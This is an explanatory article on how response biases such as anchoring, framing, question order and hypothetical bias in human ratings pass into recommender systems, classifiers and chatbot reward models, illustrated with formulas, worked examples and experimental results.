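# Whether models trained on human ratings reproduce survey response biases

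## What response biases are and how they are measured

A response bias is a systematic shift in people's answers that comes from how, when or in what setting a question is asked. Survey researchers and psychologists have documented such shifts since at least the 1940s. They now also matter in computer science because many AI systems learn by predicting people's answers, such as the stars they give a film, the comments they mark as hateful or the chatbot reply they prefer. These predictions may reproduce any bias in the answers.

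Suppose a survey shows people a bottle of wine and asks for the most they would pay for it, known as their willingness to pay. They tend to name higher sums if the survey first asks whether they would buy the bottle for $80 than if it first asks about $10. They may also name different sums when told that nine in ten buyers liked the wine than when told that one in ten did not. Seeing a much finer bottle just before may make this one seem worse. And people who must actually buy the wine with their own money often name lower sums than people answering a hypothetical question. In each case the wine is the same and only the conditions of asking differ. These conditions are everything about a question except the item being judged, including the question's wording, its place in the order, the numbers shown, the answer scale and the stakes.

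### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of an answer towards a number seen beforehand. In the classic experiment, people say whether a quantity is larger or smaller than a given number, the anchor, and then make their own estimate. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, cite an example in which people estimated the length of the Mississippi River, which is 2,320 miles. The median estimate was 300 miles among people who first considered an anchor of 70 miles and 1,500 miles among those who first considered 2,000.

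The standard design comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. A calibration group makes estimates with no anchor at all, and the experimenters then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, so that "low" and "high" mean the same thing from one question to the next. The anchoring index compares the movement in the answers with the movement in the anchors:

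anchoring index = (median answer under the high anchor − median answer under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the Mississippi, this gives (1,500 − 300) ÷ (2,000 − 70) = 1,200 ÷ 1,930, or about 0.62. An index of 0 means that the anchor had no influence, and an index of 1 means that the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. Implausibly extreme anchors enlarge the denominator and can make a strong effect look weak, so indices are comparable only between studies that place their anchors similarly.

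For factual estimates, the anchoring effect is among the most reliable in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, retested thirteen published effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. All four of their anchoring questions, including one about the height of Mount Everest, gave a significant result in every sample. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations between high-anchor and low-anchor groups, which remained large after a correction for publication bias. The same analysis found reduced or null effects when the anchor was a random number, when it was only incidentally visible, or when people's money depended on their answer.

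Price anchoring has replicated less consistently. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 MBA students whether they would buy each of six products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security numbers, then asked the most they would pay. Students with higher digits named higher prices, even though their answers could commit them to a real purchase. A Swedish replication in 2010 found the effect for five of six products. An American replication in 2012, in which participants generated the numbers on a computer, found the effect for none, and field experiments with real payments found weak or no effects.

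Yoon and colleagues tried to reconcile these results with three new experiments and a pooled analysis of old and new data. They found a significant average effect, but its size varied widely. Neither the source of the number nor the setting (classroom or laboratory) explained the disagreement. The size did depend on how far the anchors overlapped with the prices people would have named anyway, and a number outside the plausible range has little effect. Researchers also disagree about what should count as a failed replication. Another team reported that it could not replicate a related experiment from the 2003 paper, on the payment people demand for sitting through something unpleasant. The research-methods blog Data Colada pointed out that the effect of the experience's duration had also shrunk in the replication, and that the anchor's relative effect was comparable to the original. A Data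 Colada blogger also successfully repeats the social-security experiment in class every year.

Irrelevant numbers seem to influence the prices people state, but less reliably than they influence guesses about facts such as a river's length. This difference matters because rating a film or a chatbot's reply is more like stating a price, since there is no fact to recall.

### Framing and order

A framing effect is a change in answers when the same content is worded differently. Researchers measure it with a split-sample experiment, which randomly assigns each person one of two wordings. The effect is the difference between the two groups' answers. In an experiment Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of respondents answered no when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% answered yes when asked whether it should forbid them. The two answers have the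 same practical meaning, so the wording alone accounts for the gap of 16 percentage points.

The best-known framing experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), concerns a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One group chooses between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving everyone. The other group chooses between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so that either 400 people die for certain or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies. People favour the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

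An order effect is a change in answers caused by the sequence of questions, items or options. Researchers again measure it with a split sample, changing only the sequence. In a study published in 1950, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters into their country if they had first been asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters, apparently because they felt bound to grant a right they had just asked for. When people judge a series of items, a contrast effect moves a judgment away from the previous item, as when a very tall person makes the next one look short, and an assimilation effect moves it closer.

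Klein and colleagues repeated all of these, along with an experiment on answer scales in which people report how much television they watch. More people report over two and a half hours when the scale lists long durations than when it lists short ones. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

| Effect | Original study | Pooled replication | Samples with a significant effect |
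|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
| "Forbid" against "allow" | 0.65 | 1.96 | 97% |
| Lives saved against deaths | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Short against long answer scale | 0.50 | 0.49 | 67% |
| Question order (reporters) | 0.16 | 0.30 | 36% |

The percentage for question order is low mostly because many sites had only around a hundred participants, too few to detect an effect of 0.30 reliably. The pooled estimate is clearly above zero. The figure for "forbid" against "allow" is more doubtful. An effect of 1.96 implies a gap of more than 60 percentage points between the groups, about four times the gap Rugg found, so Rugg's percentages are probably the safer guide to the effect of this wording.

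As a group, these effects have replicated better than most related findings. In *Nature*, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reported that 151 of 274 published claims, or 55%, replicated. But "framing" and "context" cover many effects, and some have failed to replicate. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* (Lee, Mazar and Morewedge, 2026) lists failed replications of the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. In the paper's own 22 studies, context influenced people's choices between options more than the prices they put on the same options, provided that the options had features, such as an apartment's floor area, that closely track market prices. Naming a price seems to bring other prices to mind, which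 weakens the influence of the immediate context. Two datasets about the same goods could therefore contain framing effects of different sizes, depending on whether people chose between the goods or priced them.

### Hypothetical bias

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay or choose and what they actually pay or choose. Researchers usually measure it as a ratio, dividing the average value people state when nothing is at stake by the average value among people who must really pay. A ratio of 1 means no bias. If people value a bottle of wine at $30 on average in a hypothetical survey and $20 in a real sale, the ratio is 1.5.

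In the real sale, a buyer has a reason to understate what the item is worth to them. To prevent this, many experiments use a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. The buyer names a maximum price, the experimenter draws a price at random, and the buyer gets the item at the drawn price if it is no higher than the maximum. Naming too little risks losing a bargain and naming too much risks overpaying, so the buyer does best to name the most they would really pay. Stated values usually exceed paid ones, but the gap varies a lot with the goods and the method.

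### Whether there is a true rating to recover

Each of these measures compares groups of people who answered under different conditions, so none of them requires a correct answer, which most ratings don't have. An estimate of the Mississippi's length can be checked against the actual length, but a price for a bottle of wine is wrong only if it misstates the buyer's own preference, and two lines of research give reason to doubt that the buyer always has one.

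In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers people gave when asked the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many respondents might as well have answered at random. Converse concluded that they had no opinion but answered anyway. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and even well-informed people give them on questions they have never considered.

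The psychologist Paul Slovic gave a different account in 1995, called constructed preferences. In this account, people do care about the matter but have no finished ranking in memory. They assemble one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, and the conditions under which they are asked affect which ones do. The telling evidence is the preference reversal, in which people choose option A over option B but rate B higher on a numerical scale.

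What counts as a response bias depends on whether the respondent has a stable preference, constructs one when asked, or has no attitude at all. If the preference is stable, the bias is an error that an analyst could in principle estimate and subtract. If the preference is constructed, the answer under each wording is a real answer and no wording is neutral, so an analyst can report the difference between answers but has to argue for treating one as the standard. If the respondent has no attitude, there is no preference to recover. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these distinctions to the human ratings used to train chatbots and find some of the ratings unstable. Their signs of a genuine preference are stability over time, robustness to rewording, a link to actual behaviour and coherence with related attitudes. They accept that an annotator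 who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference and that training on it can be defensible, but they object to treating variation that follows wording or presentation order as preference. They also concede that many comparisons, where one reply is plainly better, probably rest on stable preferences.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the matter in the form of a measurement model. In their basic version, the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is a sum:

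Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the item's true label, β is error due to the item's difficulty, ρ is the annotator's stable tendency, and σ is error from temporary conditions such as fatigue. A second version, for subjective tasks such as judging hate speech, lets the true label differ between annotators. The sum has no term for the questionnaire. If every annotator works from the same wording, any shift the wording causes affects all the labels and is indistinguishable from μ in the data. Adding annotators averages out individual tendencies and temporary errors but does not remove a shared shift.

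### Training labels as survey answers

A rating model is any model trained to predict the ratings, labels or choices people give. Recommender systems predict how a customer will rate a film or a product. Text classifiers predict whether annotators would call a post offensive. Reward models score chatbot answers, and developers use the scores in preference tuning, which trains a language model to give answers that people or a reward model prefer. Researchers also build models to predict willingness to pay, and they use general-purpose language models as simulated survey respondents, sometimes after further training on people's answers to surveys and experiments.

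Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) proposed in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that the labels used to train such models are in effect survey answers, with the same kinds of errors. A labelling screen looks much like a web survey, with a prompt and a set of options, and the mental work is similar. In the standard account, a respondent understands the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgment and matches that judgment to one of the options, and any of these steps can go wrong. The work is also tiring, so people take shortcuts, which survey researchers call satisficing. They settle for the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the question suggests, or click the same position all the way down the page.

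The three authors predicted from this that labels would change if a question were split across screens or its items were reordered. Their prediction closest to anchoring concerns pre-labels, which a machine suggests and a person confirms or corrects. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) shows a task of this kind, in which a company's table gives its emissions as 533, the AI suggests 523, and the worker has to say whether the suggestion is right. In a close parallel from surveys, respondents who see their answer from a previous wave tend to report that it still applies, even when it is out of date.

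The parallel between surveys and labelling has limits, some of which Eckman and colleagues acknowledge. Survey respondents answer many different questions, mostly about themselves, whereas labellers judge a long run of similar items that aren't about them. Not every survey finding carries over to labelling. Adding a "don't know" option can change survey results dramatically, but when half the labellers in one experiment had that option, fewer than 3% chose it and the distribution of labels stayed the same. Much of the 2024 paper consists of hypotheses for others to test. Survey researchers also worry about who answers, and a pool of labellers can be unrepresentative in the same way. That problem is separate from response bias, which would remain even if the labellers were a perfect sample of the public.

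### Inheriting a bias and reproducing one

One way a model can take over a response bias is by inheriting it, meaning that its predictions are shifted because the training answers were shifted. Suppose a shop collects ratings next to a prominent display of the average, 4.5 stars, and this raises the ratings customers give. A model trained on them may predict ratings that are too high for customers who never see an average. The display would then affect the predictions even though it appears nowhere in the model's input. To detect this, a researcher has to compare models trained on answers collected under different conditions, or compare a model's predictions with answers that people gave without the display.

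A model reproduces a bias when changing how a question is asked in its input shifts its output the way it shifts people's answers. For example, a language model reproduces anchoring if its estimate of the Mississippi's length rises when the prompt first mentions 2,000 miles instead of 70. The test needs only one model and two prompts, which probably explains why such tests are so common. Evidence that a model reproduces a bias does not establish that it inherited the bias from its training ratings, or the reverse. A recommender whose input does not include a question's wording cannot reproduce a framing effect, though it may have inherited one from the questionnaire behind its ratings. A language model that follows the anchor in a prompt may have learned to do so from ordinary text, in which a number mentioned just before a question is often a useful clue to the answer.

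## How a bias in ratings passes into a trained model

Whether a model inherits a response bias depends on how the conditions of asking varied while people gave their ratings, and on whether the model receives those conditions as input. Suppose that each rating is a sum of three parts:

y = u(x) + b(x, c) + noise

Here x is the item, such as a film, and c represents the conditions under which people rate it. The term u(x) is the rating people would give the item under some standard conditions, such as a plain question with no number shown. The term b(x, c) is the response bias, the amount by which the actual conditions shift that rating. The noise averages to zero. If people have a stable preference, u(x) is that preference. If they construct their answers when asked, u(x) is only the answer they would give under the conditions the analyst chose as standard, but the algebra is the same.

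### What a model learns when the conditions are hidden

Developers often train a rating model by minimising squared error, the average squared difference between its predictions and the ratings. If the model's only input is x, it has to make one prediction, f, for every rating of the same item, whatever the conditions behind each rating. Its average squared error on that item is

average of (y − f)² = f² − 2f × (average of y) + average of y²

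which is smallest when f equals the average of y. Since the noise averages out, the trained model predicts

f(x) = u(x) + the average of b(x, c) over the conditions under which people rated x

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater was or the day of the week. The proof assumes that the model can fit every item separately. A real recommender estimates a film's rating partly from similar films, so it can also spread a bias to films whose own ratings were unaffected.

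The effect of the bias on the model now depends on c. When everyone rates under the same conditions, the average shift equals the shift under those conditions, and the model reproduces it in full. If the shop's display of its average rating adds 0.3 stars to every rating, every prediction is 0.3 stars too high for customers who never see the display. The ranking of the products is still right, unless the display raises some products' ratings more than others. Testing the model on ratings it was not trained on does not reveal the error, because those ratings are also 0.3 stars too high.

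When the conditions vary at random across items, upward and downward shifts cancel. Suppose raters are half a star too generous early in a long survey and half a star too harsh towards the end. If the survey shuffles its films, each film gets about as many early ratings as late ones, so these shifts largely disappear from the averages. Shifts that all go the same way remain, so if a random half of the customers see the display, every prediction is 0.15 stars too high.

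Rating bias damages a recommender most when the conditions under which people rate an item depend on the item. Suppose a streaming service asks about comedies on Friday evenings and about documentaries on Monday mornings, and people are more generous on Fridays. The model ranks comedies too high because the Friday increase is counted as quality. Statisticians call this confounding, and the data can't be used to correct it because nobody rated a documentary on a Friday.

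Finally, the model may receive c as an input alongside x. Its best prediction is then u(x) + b(x, c), so it reproduces the bias. But an analyst can hold c fixed and compare all items on equal terms, as long as the training data include similar items under different conditions. Language models often receive c, since the wording of a question is part of their prompt.

### A worked example with anchors

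Suppose that an anchor a pulls a rating part of the way towards itself:

y = (1 − w)u + wa

Raising the anchor by one point raises the rating by w points, so w is the anchoring index. In this example, w is 0.3, about half the index for the Mississippi question, and two films have true scores of 6 and 5 out of 10. The table gives their average ratings, which a model trained on the films alone would also predict.

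| Anchors shown to raters | Better film (true score 6) | Worse film (true score 5) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 for both films | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 or 8, at random for each rating | 5.85 | 5.15 | 0.7 |
| 3 for the better film, 8 for the worse | 5.1 | 5.9 | −0.8 |

In the last row, the better film gets 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1 and the worse one gets 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. The order flips when w times the difference between the anchors exceeds (1 − w) times the difference between the true scores. With w = 0.3, anchors five points apart can reverse any two films whose true scores differ by less than about 2.1 points. For these two films, any w above one sixth reverses the order. A recommender creates this kind of link between anchor and item when it shows people its own predictions while they rate.

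Random anchors average 5.5, which gives expected ratings of 5.85 and 5.15. The better film ranks first again, but the gap shrinks to 0.7 because the film's true score makes up only 70% of each rating. This matters when a service combines ratings from different sources, because a third film with a true score of 5.9, rated without an anchor, would rank above the better film at 5.85. Randomisation also corrects the order only on average. If each film has a single rating, there is a one in four chance that the better film was rated with the anchor of 3 and the worse one with the anchor of 8, which gives the same wrong order as before.

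If the service recorded the anchors, it can estimate both w and u. The better film's ratings average 5.1 after an anchor of 3 and 6.6 after an anchor of 8. Dividing the difference of 1.5 by the 5 points between the anchors gives w = 0.3, and solving the formula for u then gives 6. But the estimate of u depends on the formula being right. The same ratings also fit a rule in which the anchor adds 0.3a to a true score of 4.2. The service could distinguish the two rules only with ratings given without an anchor, which would average 6 under the first rule and 4.2 under the second.

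### Pairwise choices

Many reward models learn from choices rather than scores. A rater reads two chatbot answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard way to model such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability of choosing A is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when r_A − r_B is 1 and 88% when it is 2. This difference is also the log-odds of choosing A, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that developers look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, and that only differences between scores affect that probability.

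A constant shift therefore cancels. If the conditions under which people are asked add the same amount k to the appeal of every answer, then (r_A + k) − (r_B + k) = r_A − r_B, and the choices stay the same. The shop display that added 0.3 stars to every rating would not change pairwise choices.

Position effects do not cancel so neatly. Suppose that answer A is truly better by 1 on the log-odds scale, and that being shown first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds while being shown second subtracts 1. If A always came second, its advantage would disappear and raters would choose it half the time. If A always came first, its advantage would appear to double. Suppose instead that the developer randomises the order:

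- A comes first: log-odds of 1 + 1 = 2, so raters choose it 88.1% of the time.
- A comes second: log-odds of 1 − 1 = 0, so raters choose it 50% of the time.
- Overall: raters choose A 69.0% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.80.

Without any position effect, raters would choose A 73.1% of the time. Going first raises this by 15 percentage points, while going second lowers it by 23, because the curve that turns scores into probabilities flattens as it approaches 100%. A model that does not receive the position as input therefore learns a score difference of 0.80 instead of 1. If the model includes a term for position, it can recover the true difference.

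Statisticians call this shrinkage noncollapsibility, and it can be large. In *Making apples from oranges*, Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) give a medical example in which a randomly assigned treatment multiplies every patient's odds of an outcome by 10, and patients' baseline odds differ widely because of another characteristic. If that characteristic is left out of the analysis, the treatment appears to multiply the odds by only about 1.6. In *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021) stress that this is separate from confounding, since it occurs even when the omitted factor is unrelated to the treatment. It does not occur in linear models, so if a random shift of plus or minus 1 affected scores instead of choices, the average gap between two items would not change. The films' gap shrank to 0.7 because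 anchored raters gave less weight to the film, which is a separate effect.

The shrinkage is also uneven. If three answers have true scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the same randomised position effect, neighbouring answers appear to differ by 0.80. This implies that the best and worst differ by 1.60, but comparing those two directly gives 1.67, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly.

### Biases that choices turn into quality

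The mismatch in that example is small. Larger ones arise when raters examine some comparisons more carefully than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds = default + attention × true difference

The default includes the influence of order, format or first impressions. Attention is low when the relevant difference is hard to notice, for example when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. A near-even split in raters' choices can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good or that raters missed a large difference between them.

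If the default depends on a feature of the answers, such as a familiar format, the Bradley-Terry model still fits the data perfectly, but each answer's fitted score becomes attention × true score + format bonus. This is the pairwise version of the Friday comedies example. Randomising the order of the answers doesn't remove the bonus, because the format stays with the answer.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking without any default. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when all pairs are equally common in the data, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average probability of winning, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Suppose raters choose A over B 52% of the time, A over C 52% of the time and B over C 62% of the time. A beats both rivals, but its average is 52% and B's is 55%, so the model ranks B first. Xing would attribute such a pattern to C's faults being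 obvious next to B and easy to miss next to A. Weighting choices by their reliability could help, but only if the developer can measure that reliability. In human votes on chatbots from the site Chatbot Arena, Xing found more inconsistency of this circular kind than chance would produce, though other causes could also contribute.

The Borda count also gives little weight to how much a preference matters. Suppose advice about student grants is worth 10 to one student in five and 0 to the rest, while some other advice is worth 1 to everyone. The grant advice has the higher average value, 2 against 1, but loses 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar example to show how a model trained on choices can differ from one trained on scores. Giving little weight to strength of preference can be an advantage when responses are biased. If the 10s came from a few sessions with an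 extreme anchor, they would distort the average score but hardly affect the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a condition under which the two methods agree on the ranking, which is that the hidden context causes the same distribution of random shifts for every option. They prove that without such a condition, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from choices alone, however many there are.

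They also trained reward models on a real dataset with a hidden condition, the instructions given to raters. For half of the comparisons, raters were told to pick the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half, the more harmless one. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half and 25% for a model trained on both without information about the instructions. The raters were answering a different question in each half, so the gap between the halves isn't a response bias in the usual sense, but the result fits the prediction that a model blends the conditions it has no information about.

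### Why hypothetical bias is harder

In the anchoring example, raters saw different anchors, so the service could estimate the effect by comparing them. A survey about hypothetical purchases usually has no such variation, because nobody who answers it has to pay. Suppose that everyone inflates their answers by the same unknown factor k:

stated price = k × u(x)

If people say on average that they would pay $30 for a bottle of wine, they might really pay $30 if the inflation factor k is 1, $20 if it is 1.5, or $15 if it is 2. More answers would give a more precise average but would not show which of these is true. Asking about other wines would not show it either, because doubling k and halving every true value u(x) gives the same stated prices. The survey does show how much people value one wine relative to another. If a second bottle averages $15, people value the first twice as much whatever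 k is, so a shop could use the survey to decide which wine to stock but not what to charge for it.

One real sale would change this. If people pay $20 for the first bottle, then k = 1.5 and the second is worth $10. This assumes that k is the same for both bottles, but in practice hypothetical bias varies between goods. If every wine had its own k, a sale of one would not help to estimate what the others are worth.

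Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for a person who learns by trial and error. The person repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds with an unknown probability. A biased person misreads a fixed share of the outcomes. Suppose two options succeed 60% and 20% of the time, and the biased person mistakes half of all failures for successes. This person sees success rates of 80% and 60%, and so behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options really succeed that often. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two people is making them, however long the observer watches. The proof assumes that both people start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule.

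Intervening can help an observer detect a bias. People with confirmation bias discount evidence against what they already believe. If the observer makes a person's favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives it up, while a person with a strong enough confirmation bias keeps choosing it. The same test can miss a fixed bias. Someone who overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased person does. A test therefore has to change something to which biased and unbiased people would respond differently. For hypothetical bias, that means making some of the payments real.

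### Separating preference from bias in general

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by two parts: a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The paper shows that if the planner can be anything, even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation cannot work out what the person wants. Any reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

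An equivalent argument applies to ratings. For any function h(x), adding h(x) to u(x) and subtracting it from b(x, c) leaves every rating unchanged. An experiment that varies the conditions measures the difference in bias between two conditions, because h(x) cancels. But it does not show which condition, if either, is free of bias.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Some absurd explanations are very short, for example that the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of almost the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and is consistently wrong about how to get it.

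They also argue that a sensible explanation would be much longer than the absurd ones. In their example, the social security experiment, a full account would have to specify how strong anchoring is for each person and product, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is informal and less convincing, because a long explanation can still be the shortest one that accounts for all of a person's behaviour. But the opposite explanation is a problem whether or not this argument holds. All of this depends on allowing any planner at all, and they conclude that researchers need some assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that these assumptions can't come from observing behaviour.

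These assumptions can be modest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) considers an observer who already knows what a person wants in some tasks. The observer can learn the person's biases from those tasks and correct for them in others, much as one real wine sale reveals the inflation factor. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player serving in a game. Reasonably assuming that the player wants to win makes it easier to infer what the player believes.

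Asking a different kind of question can also help. In the model of fast and slow thinking in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), choices between two options do not reveal which one a person would prefer on reflection, but adding choices among three options does. This holds only if the model is right about how the two kinds of thinking interact, and an analyst's assumptions about people will rarely be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that a tiny error in such assumptions can in theory cause a large error in the inferred preferences, though only in a contrived example. Under further assumptions, the error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model of people, and in the paper's experiments better models of people consistently led to better estimates of what they wanted. A rough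 estimate of a response bias may therefore be worth using.

### Errors by item, annotator and occasion

Chew and colleagues instead divide label errors by item, annotator and occasion. They applied their measurement model to 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the labels, including their own, without knowing who had given them.

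Where the errors seemed to come from depended on how the researchers defined an error, even though the labels were the same. When they counted any departure from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items, and errors varied more between items than between annotators. When they counted only labels that an annotator later rejected as wrong, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items, and nearly all the systematic variation was between annotators. The exact figures are less certain because four annotators are too few to measure differences between annotators well, and because the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the annotators' disagreements, which probably inflates the ninefold figure.

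Chew and colleagues could separate the effects of items from those of annotators because all four annotators labelled the same items. They warn that these effects are hard to tell apart in sparser data, and they leave the effects of task design and order to future work. To add the way a question is asked to their model, people would similarly need to label at least some of the same items under more than one version of the question.

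## Recommender systems trained on ratings anchored by their own predictions

Film and shopping sites often display a predicted rating close to where customers enter their own. If the prediction acts as an anchor, it shifts the ratings used to train the next version of the recommender, so errors in the predictions can feed back into the model. Several experiments have tested whether displayed predictions shift people's ratings, but far fewer have tested how the shifted ratings affect a model trained on them.

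### How displayed predictions change ratings

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier ratings. People shown a "predicted" rating one point above or below their original one tended to shift their new rating in the same direction. Users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions, but their ratings still shifted towards the predictions shown. They were rating from memory, so they may have used the prediction to fill in what they had forgotten.

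Gediminas Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt, Shawn Curley and Jingjing Zhang therefore tested people who had just watched or read the item. They reported three experiments in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011) and published a journal version as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013).

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Apart from a control group, everyone saw an invented system rating of 1.5 or 4.5 just before or just after the episode. Some of those who saw it beforehand read that the recommender was in early development and that its rating was tentative. The others read only that "our recommender system" expected them to give that rating. The table shows the average ratings.

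| Description of the system and timing | Shown 1.5 | Shown 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caveat, before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| No caveat, after the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Early development, before the episode | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

The control group, which saw no system rating, gave the episode an average of 3.22 stars. The gap of 0.70 stars in the first row equals 0.71 standard deviations. Dividing the 0.70 stars by the three stars between the anchors gives a w of about 0.23, where w is the weight of the anchor in the formula from the previous section.

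Showing people the system rating before the episode rather than after it made no significant difference. If a low rating worked by making viewers more critical while they watched, showing it after the episode should have had little effect. The anchor therefore seems to act when people decide what rating to give.

The description of the system mattered more. When viewers read that the recommender was still in development, the gap fell from 0.70 to 0.25 stars, not significantly different from zero. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that the effect is not purely numerical, because a number alone should shift ratings equally whatever its source. People apparently treat the prediction as information and discount it when they trust the system less. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The groups had only about 30 people each, and if the description made no difference, groups of that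 size would still produce a change at least that large about one time in five. The 2011 paper also reports the effect for the system in development as 0.16 standard deviations, whereas its own averages imply about 0.27.

Anchors that carry no information can also move ratings. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023), in *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, paid 246 participants according to how accurately they rated a product's quality on a slider with no numbers. The screen showed a range that contained the true quality, so the best answer was the middle of the range. Some participants also saw a suggested rating at the very top of the slider, which could not be right because it was always outside the range. They still gave higher ratings than participants who saw no suggestion. A suggestion at the very bottom had no effect. Trust in the source may therefore strengthen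 an anchor, but an anchor may not need it to have an effect.

The second sitcom-style experiment used a real recommender based on collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating of one item from their ratings of similar items. Items count as similar if other people tend to rate them alike. Each of 197 new participants watched a show they had not seen, for which the system predicted a rating between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. One group saw the actual prediction, one saw it raised by 1.5 stars, one saw it lowered by 1.5 stars, and one saw no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 stars above the actual prediction in the "raised" group and 0.12 below it in the "lowered" group. The difference between these two groups is 0.53 standard deviations and implies a w of about 0.17. People who saw the actual prediction gave the same average rating, relative to it, as people who saw none. The anchoring formula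 also implies this, because an anchor equal to a person's own opinion does not change their rating.

In the first experiment, the low anchor had a larger effect than the high anchor. In the second, the two effects were about equal overall, but the high anchor had the larger effect among the 102 people who happened to watch the same comedy. Adomavicius and colleagues attribute this to the particular shows, though with so few people per group it could also be chance.

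In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes and then 40 more with a predicted rating next to each. Ten of these predictions were genuine, and the experimenters had raised or lowered the other 30 by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. Lowering the prediction by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 stars produced ratings that averaged 0.23, 0.41 and 0.53 stars below the genuine prediction. Raising it by the same amounts produced ratings that averaged 0.07, 0.28 and 0.53 stars above it. The effect was roughly linear, at 0.35 stars for each star of change in the prediction, so even a small error in a prediction moves ratings a little. The correlation between the change in the prediction and the shift in the rating averaged 0.37 across individuals but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87.

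*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the later experiments, which found similar effects for films and songs. In one, participants could buy songs at a price they chose, up to 99 cents. Raising the displayed prediction by one star increased the price they offered by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. For jokes, the average rating from other users had about as much influence as a personalized prediction, and showing both had no more effect than showing one. A shop that displays only average ratings therefore has the same anchoring problem.

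### From anchored ratings to the next prediction

Adomavicius and colleagues use the term "preference pollution" for any effect of a system's recommendation on the rating a person gives after trying the item. They call this a bias because developers assume it does not happen, without implying that users are irrational. A viewer torn between three and four stars may have good reason to consider what similar people thought. But the developer then treats the rating as independent evidence of the viewer's taste, even though the system's own prediction influenced it.

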